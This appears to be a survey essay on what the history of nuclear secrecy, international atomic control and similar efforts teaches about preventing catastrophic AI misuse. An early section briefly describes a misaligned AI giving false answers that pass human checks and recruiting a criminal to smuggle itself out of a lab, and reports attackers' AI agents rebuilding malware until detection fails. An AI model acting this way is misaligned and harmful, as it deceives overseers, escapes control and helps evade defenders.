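# Historical lessons from controlling dangerous technologies for preventing catastrophic AI misuse

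## Catastrophic misuse and the use of historical comparisons

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a person, group or state to cause mass death or damage on a national or global scale. The clearest example would be a nuclear attack on a city, and another would be the release of a contagious pathogen. Governments and scientists have tried for about eighty years to prevent such acts through treaties, secrecy, inspections, export rules and voluntary pauses in research. People who fear the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that record, but they disagree over whether it proves that governments can contain a dangerous technology or that they can't.

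### Misuse, accidents and misaligned systems

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. People disagree less about uses that could cause mass death, but some disagreement remains, because a state that builds such a weapon will usually call it a deterrent.

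*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, classifies AI risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user does, as when a hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that pass human checking although it has the information to know they are false. In a mistake, there is no intent to harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance and causes a blackout. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper separates these categories because they need different remedies. A developer can withhold access from a human adversary and watch for suspicious use, while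 a misaligned system calls for different training and closer oversight. Real cases can combine categories, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle it out of the laboratory.

Their definition of misuse also requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. This condition suits a company selling access to a chatbot, but it excludes a government that builds a weapon for its own use. Much of the history of nuclear and biological weapons involves governments doing this, so a definition meant to cover that history has to drop the condition.

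*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse does not require a fault in the AI system, since a system can do harm by following a harmful instruction exactly. What the user can achieve depends on the user's ability, the system's ability and circumstances such as the task, the available tools and any restrictions on use. Uplift is the gain over what the same person could do without AI, and it can be large for one user and close to zero for another. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies the same logic in its coding rule. Coders look at the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. They therefore count harm as misuse when a fraudster uses a system that works as designed, but not when a design fault causes harm in ordinary use.

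### AI misuse in late 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists the main forms of malicious use: scams, blackmail and fake sexual images; political manipulation; cyberattacks; and help with biological or chemical weapons. When several developers tested their 2025 models, they could not rule out that the models could help with such weapons. Harms from AI-generated media are well documented, but the evidence for some graver dangers comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

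OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case at the ordinary end of the range of misuse. ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, promoted an "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of a professor of food science. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

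AI played a modest part in the operation. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, instructing it to hide any sign of a Russian author, and to draw logos for Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles and country reports on the website. Few people saw a typical post.

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America, which it rated 5 on a six-point scale of impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. Yet most of the group's supposed research came from local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. OpenAI said that this operation and an Iranian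 one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). That comparison gives some reason to think we can learn from older cases.

AI changed more in the cyber case. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and arms companies. Its methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

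This kind of spying predates AI, but the speed at which GTG-20006 repaired its malicious software was new. Normally, once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malicious software, the attacker has to start again, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its software and, if one was, alter and rebuild the software until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get round a new detection faster than defenders can produce one.

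Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical, so they show what attackers can do but are a poor guide to how often they do it. Nearly all of them involved models less capable than Claude Mythos, which the company first released only to selected organisations. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users in that sample stood out for their orchestration, roughly the ability to organise AI into a working operation, and no longer for their technical skill.

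These are cases of espionage, theft and propaganda, not catastrophe. But according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed. Earlier technologies are attractive comparisons in this position because the results of efforts to control them are already known.

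### Dual use and the five places of control

Nearly every technology in this history is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) compares a system built for harm to a weapon and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a person can use to build a shed or break a skull. Most AI is general-purpose. A model that can write working software can also write malicious software, and no one has found a clean way to remove only the second ability.

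Few people want to ban a useful tool outright because it can be misused, so a control has to target something narrower. It can target knowledge, materials, makers, users, or conduct, meaning what people do with the technology once they have it. The AI examples below come from Anderljung and Hazell's survey.

| Place of control | Everyday example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A bank keeps the design of its alarm system to itself | Researchers hold back a finding that could do serious harm |
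| Materials | US pharmacies limit sales of cold medicines that contain an ingredient for methamphetamine | The US restricts exports of AI chips to China |
| Makers | A fireworks factory needs a licence | Developers assess a model for dangerous abilities before they release it |
| Users | A driver has to pass a test | A company checks customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists |
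| Conduct | Speed limits | Filters block certain requests, and some laws punish people who distribute fake pornography |

Controls fail in different ways depending on where they are applied. Nobody can call back knowledge once it is out. A control on materials can work even when everyone knows the recipe, but only if the material is hard to get from other suppliers. Controls on users and conduct work best when someone controls access to the technology. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

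A restriction may also reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They think restrictions on what AI can do, or on who can use it, are justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. Catastrophic misuse meets the second condition by definition, so people mostly argue about the other two, and they turn to history to settle those arguments.

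### What an argument from analogy claims

We can expect a control that worked or failed in the past to do the same for AI only if we can say through what mechanism and under what conditions it did so, and that those conditions hold again. Saying that AI is like nuclear weapons does not establish this.

In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be the better model. Vermeer doesn't claim to know which kind of AI will emerge.

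Inspections can help limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes equipment that is hard to build and hard to hide. This works only if the essential ingredient is scarce and its production is visible. That condition seems to hold, more or less, for training a leading AI system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and training also takes a great deal of specialised computing hardware. Inspectors in data centres might therefore do for AI some of what they do for uranium. But the condition does not hold for copying a trained system, which can be downloaded. The analogy supports controls on developers before a model is released, but offers very little support for controls afterwards.

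Critics can challenge an argument from historical comparison in two ways. AI may differ from the earlier technology in some condition that matters, or the control may have been credited with something that would have happened anyway. For example, inspections don't explain why a country has no bomb if it never wanted one. The second objection is easy to overlook because a control's apparent success means that something didn't happen, which can have many causes. Failures can be more instructive because they often reveal which condition was missing. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on three earlier technologies, grants that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI and argues for comparing several.

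### Two kinds of advocacy

Someone also has to persuade people to adopt a control. Evidence-based advocacy does this with systematic evidence such as measurements, calculations or studies. Informal advocacy uses personal appeals, essays, stories, films or protests, without such evidence. An informal appeal may well be right, since the label describes only the method.

The polygraph, or lie detector, which the same essay describes, is a low-stakes example of both. In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer in California, used the machine to investigate a missing diamond, with 90 women in a boarding house as suspects. One woman's blood pressure dropped during her interrogation, and after days of further questioning she confessed. Journalists loved the story, and it made the device famous although nobody had shown that it worked. Systematic evidence came much later and was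 unfavorable. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, found only "limited scientific evidence" that polygraph tests were valid, and a review by the National Academies in 2003 helped to keep them out of court. Yet the 1983 report also estimated that more than a million tests a year took place in hiring outside the federal government.

Judges and employers could have read the same studies. They probably acted differently because judges had a rule, dating from a 1920s murder trial, that scientific evidence must come from methods generally accepted by scientists, and employers had no such rule. Evidence seems to have more influence when decision-makers are required to consider it.

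Real campaigns usually combine the two methods. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. It was a personal appeal from a famous scientist, but its warning came from laboratory physics. Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 likewise combines measured detail with a single striking story, which readers will probably remember long after the figure of 832 banned accounts.

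### Five questions for each case

The same questions make one episode comparable with another:

1. What did the control cover? The answer is one or more of the five places.
2. Who had to agree? A handful of colleagues can settle in an afternoon what rival governments may not settle in a decade.
3. Could anyone check compliance? Checking whether a party keeps an agreement is called verification, and without it each side has to take the other's word.
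4. What persuaded the people who decided? What campaigners said is usually on record. What moved the decision is harder to establish, and the timing of events or the decision-makers' own accounts may be the only clues.
5. Did the control hold, for how long, and against whom? Many controls slow a technology down without stopping it, or stop amateurs and not states.

American courts restricted the use of polygraph results as evidence, but anyone could still build or own the machine. Only judges had to agree to the restriction, and scientific opinion did much to persuade them. Compliance was easy to check because trials are mostly public and lawyers on the losing side have a strong reason to complain about violations. The restriction largely held in court, but most private employers could still test job applicants until Congress prohibited them from doing so in 1988.

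## Secrecy and persuasion among the fission physicists, 1939 to 1945

Physicists were the first to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and they started before any such weapon existed. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. A single fission releases very little energy, so a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each fission split more nuclei. If every fission causes two more, eighty doublings turn one fission into about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But some neutrons always escape through the surface, and in a small lump too many escape for the reaction to keep going. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass. Whether anyone could build a bomb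 therefore depended largely on how many neutrons a fission releases and how big the critical mass is, and in January 1939 nobody knew either number.

### Szilard's campaign and the Paris papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about this for years. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

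Fission made the danger much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that fission work should stay secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and, when asked to explain, called a chain reaction a remote possibility, about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent isn't remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

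On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

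The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then argued about whether to let the journal print them. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality but gave way to the majority. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

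At the end of March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

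Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues doubted a pact proposed by two refugees would hold. If someone broke it, Joliot's team would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away, because physicists still imagined one made of tons of natural uranium. They believed the secret was already out, because an American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the team's discovery. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

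The next French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have led Soviet scientists to do the same.

Weart thinks that Szilard came "within an inch of success", which seems generous. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they heard about fission. A pact could have hidden the measurements for a while but not the idea, least of all from the country where Hahn worked. Still, war was less than five months away, and even a short delay might have mattered.

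### How American journals came to censor fission papers

In 1940 Szilard tried again to keep fission research secret, starting with papers he could influence. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor to delay printing it. He also used the paper as a threat, and Albert Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless the government did something about uranium.

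That spring Szilard persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was in proof. He also asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

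Then on 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked a committee of the National Research Council into considering censorship. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to his subcommittee before printing them. It would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the physicists had imposed censorship on all American fission research, without any help from the government.

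The war is the obvious reason Breit's procedure worked when the plan of 1939 had failed, since German troops were then overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. But Breit also had an official position, whereas Szilard in 1939 had no job or home, and Breit needed agreement in only one country. Compliance was also easy to check, because a breach would appear in print. But the committee had no way to check what physicists told each other in private or told foreign agents.

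### What the secrecy achieved

Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite is the usual example of a secret that mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi found that carbon absorbs few neutrons. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption, and Germany relied on heavy water from then on. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the conventional account, in which Bothe's error ended German work on graphite. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to a different approach, had they known it, and conceivably changed the course of the war.

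But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) blames German materials more than German physics. One German calculation put the highest tolerable neutron absorption for carbon at 7.8 millibarns, a unit of area. Bothe's result was 7.5, give or take 1, while modern simulations give about 3.2. Bothe had used an inaccurate constant, as Fermi did, but his graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The steel industry was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite. American firms had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and the graphite they made for Fermi's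 first reactor contained roughly a fifth as much boron, or its equivalent, as German graphite.

If Park and colleagues are right, knowing Fermi's number would have led the Germans to look for impurities, which Hanle did anyway, but would not have given them cleaner coke. Ord thinks the secrecy probably did push Germany towards heavy water, but he also notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans seem to have missed. An earlier hint could still have helped them in 1941, before the army lost interest, but the case that secrecy had a decisive effect looks weak.

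In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Katja Grace reached a similarly mixed verdict on Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that they probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events could have gone. They may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

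Secrecy also drew attention to the work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in Physics Today. The effect of Flerov's letter is uncertain, though the story is often told to show that secrecy is futile. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, the letter alone probably cannot explain what followed. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, with first alerting Stalin to the Western plans in early 1942.

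Open publication had also given the Soviets a warning. In a *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov proposed military use of atomic energy, based largely on papers published abroad. The Soviet project stayed small during the war. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin made it a high industrial priority only after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee on 20 August 1945.

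The Soviets probably learned more from a deletion in the Smyth Report than from the physicists' silence. The US government released the report, an official account meant to mark which facts scientists could discuss, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The first version mistakenly mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and that the missing sentence alerted them to the problem.

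Spies did far more damage than either. In September 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a roughly two-month-old summary of Britain's atomic research. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, where the US designed the bomb, supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium weapon. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages, and historians often estimate that it saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Recruiters rarely offered money because they found that scientists responded better to appeals to the good of the world.

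### Secrecy about AI methods

Ord infers from this record that even an AI developer with security as strict as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals in roughly two months to two years. The rivals would then follow so closely that the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety, so Ord concludes that safety research can't wait until powerful AI is nearly finished.

At least one recent case fits that timing. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but concealed the model's raw reasoning and the details of its training. OpenAI's lead over openly available models lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek released a description of its method along with it.

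This is better evidence about how rivals catch up than about leaks. OpenAI had already announced that o1 improved with more trial-and-error training and more time to think, and a rival that knows an approach works knows where to put its effort. Ord makes a similar point about the atomic bomb, whose feasibility was one of the most important secrets until Hiroshima revealed it. OpenAI also guarded o1 less strictly than the army guarded Los Alamos. The case suggests that ordinary commercial secrecy can delay rivals by months, but we can't infer from it how long stricter security would delay them.

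The second half of Ord's inference, that rivals who obtain the ideas will be close behind, fits the nuclear record less well. The Soviets had Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945 but didn't test a weapon until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still didn't test one until 1952. Both had to build an industry, and the Soviets were also short of uranium. In AI the nearest equivalent is computing hardware, so a developer whose methods leak might keep its lead over rivals with fewer chips. It would lose that protection if someone stole the trained model.

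Secrecy can also harm a project from within. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a work that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that it can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The team correctly calculated that it would not, but no outsider could check the work. In a later calculation, for a 1954 test, American weapons scientists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. An AI company that keeps its methods secret for good reasons may still need outsiders to check its safety calculations.

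### The Einstein letter and the British calculations

Szilard wanted scientists to keep quiet and governments to act. He drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in the summer of 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it in October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

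At the committee's first meeting, an army colonel said it was naive to expect a new explosive to contribute much to defence, because morale wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that, in that case, perhaps someone should cut the army's budget. The colonel promptly agreed to give the physicists $2,000 for graphite, and the committee promised $6,000 in all. The money did not arrive until spring 1940. In the meantime, according to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

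In Britain two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a secret memorandum in early 1940 with a different kind of argument. The French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of the critical mass in 1939, and it ran to tons. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, if fast neutrons drove the reaction. Their answer was "something like a pound or two". The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the estimates with what happened:

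| Estimate | Uranium needed | Explosive energy |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | Critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a neutron reflector | – |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Critical mass of a pound or two; 5 kg for a bomb | Several thousand tons of dynamite |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | 10 kg for a bomb | 3,600 tons of TNT |
| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | 64 kg, about 80 per cent of it uranium-235 | About 13,000 tons of TNT |

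The British were too optimistic about the material a bomb would need and far too optimistic about the money. MAUD estimated that a plant for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much. An accurate budget might well have persuaded fewer people. The scale of the critical mass was what mattered, because a bomb that needed tons of material would have been a curiosity, while an aircraft could carry one that needed a few kilograms.

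Even so, the report did not persuade the Americans by itself. Briggs filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and told Lawrence about the results. The two then pressed the case in Washington. The US programme spent about $15 million in the three years to late 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak it employed some 125,000 people. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Einstein's letter led to the committee, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused this later acceleration.

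The calculations may get too much credit, because the military situation also changed. When Einstein signed his letter, Europe was still at peace. By the time the largest American spending began, France had fallen and Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor. But Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war can't explain the first move towards a full programme.

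Germany's war also took a turn for the worse in December 1941, and its army demanded research that would produce results soon. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, judged that a bomb would take too much industry and too many years to be practicable during the war. According to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, he had refrained from calculating a precise critical mass. Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought the Germans overrated the size of the weapon because they lacked a careful estimate. The pressure of war seems to have helped the bomb's prospects where scientists had told the government it was within reach, and hurt them where they had not. The comparison is imperfect because Germany was short of materials and had driven out many of its best physicists. But by Ord's account, it spent more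 on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could fund a big project it believed in.

These warnings hastened the weapon's development. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to start production quickly because the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940, but the German army gave up the project in 1942, before the American one reached full scale. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail. A government warned about a dangerous technology may treat the warning mainly as a reason to build it first.

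### The appeals of 1945

After Germany's defeat in 1945, some of the scientists wanted restraint in using the bomb. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and set off an arms race. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place. The official committee on the bomb's use asked four senior physicists, Fermi, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender, and they reluctantly concluded that it could not.

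On 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them. The petition never reached him. Truman's public warning to Japan later that month did not mention a new kind of weapon.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, discusses a study of these failures by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. The study's strong thesis is that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved. Oliphant's success supports Langosco's caution, since Oliphant was a foreign visitor with no authority in Washington.

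Oliphant offered a government at war a weapon it might badly need, with calculations its own experts could check. The scientists who signed appeals in 1945 wanted the government to hold back a weapon that had already cost nearly $2 billion. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. The scientists could answer only with a forecast of how the Soviet Union would behave, which they could not test in a laboratory. They also had no regular way to put their case to the president, because Bush had told the project's scientists in 1941 to leave policy alone. After Hiroshima the bomb was no longer secret, and many of them took their case to Congress and the public, who were soon discussing proposals for international atomic control.

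## International control of nuclear technology, from the Baruch Plan to inspections

International control of atomic energy was proposed before the first bomb was built. Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. His memorandum for Roosevelt warned of an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information, but it did not explain how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, when he had mainly made the president suspect that he was a security risk.

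Vannevar Bush and James Conant made a similar case from inside the government. In September 1944 they advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was about right, since the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. By November 1945 Bush had a plan that began with sharing basic science, went on to inspections and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of the plan after he found the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and Washington then needed a proposal to put to it.

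### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. They turned to a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer. The group's report, finished in March 1946, held that inspections alone would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to detect a change of purpose. If the rules barred countries from owning such plants, finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

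The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own every uranium mine and refinery and every plant that could make bomb material, and run its own reactors and laboratories. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Denaturing could not actually do this, though the consultants believed it could. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would have a decisive head start. The United States would hand over its information, its plants and finally its bombs in phases, though the report did not specify when the country would stop making bombs.

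The plan would have restricted countries more than the UN Charter did and intruded further on their territory. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its appeal to the fear of atomic war, the feeling after 1945 that ordinary politics had failed, the new influence of the United States and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it. Bohr had asked for something similar in 1944, without success. Unlike Bohr, the consultants had a detailed design and an official commission, but they also wrote after Hiroshima, so we can't tell how much their better argument contributed to the plan's appeal.

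### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

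| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | International authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private companies mine and refine | States keep their plants |
| Early steps | Both sides disclose information in phases | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
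| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Transparency and cooperation more than punishment | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws; the veto stays |

The public argument was about the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to use this power to shield a violator. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whether or not it had cast a veto, and no vote would give them a better option. By then Baruch had told the American public that denying violators the veto was essential, which left him little room to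 compromise.

The order of steps mattered much more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their atomic progress and of their uranium deposits. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would reveal both at the start, and the United States could then withdraw and keep its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the opposite defect, since the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone had established what the Soviets were building. Historians believe Moscow offered it for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept.

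At the end of December 1946, the American proposal received ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto because the Soviets could still block the proposal in the Security Council. By 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 100 atomic bombs, nearly all of them American, and by 1959 they had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

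### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet atomic plants to bomb and where they were. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because several American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. The two sides also could not find an order of steps that favoured neither of them, because whoever disclosed or disarmed first would be worse off if the process stopped halfway.

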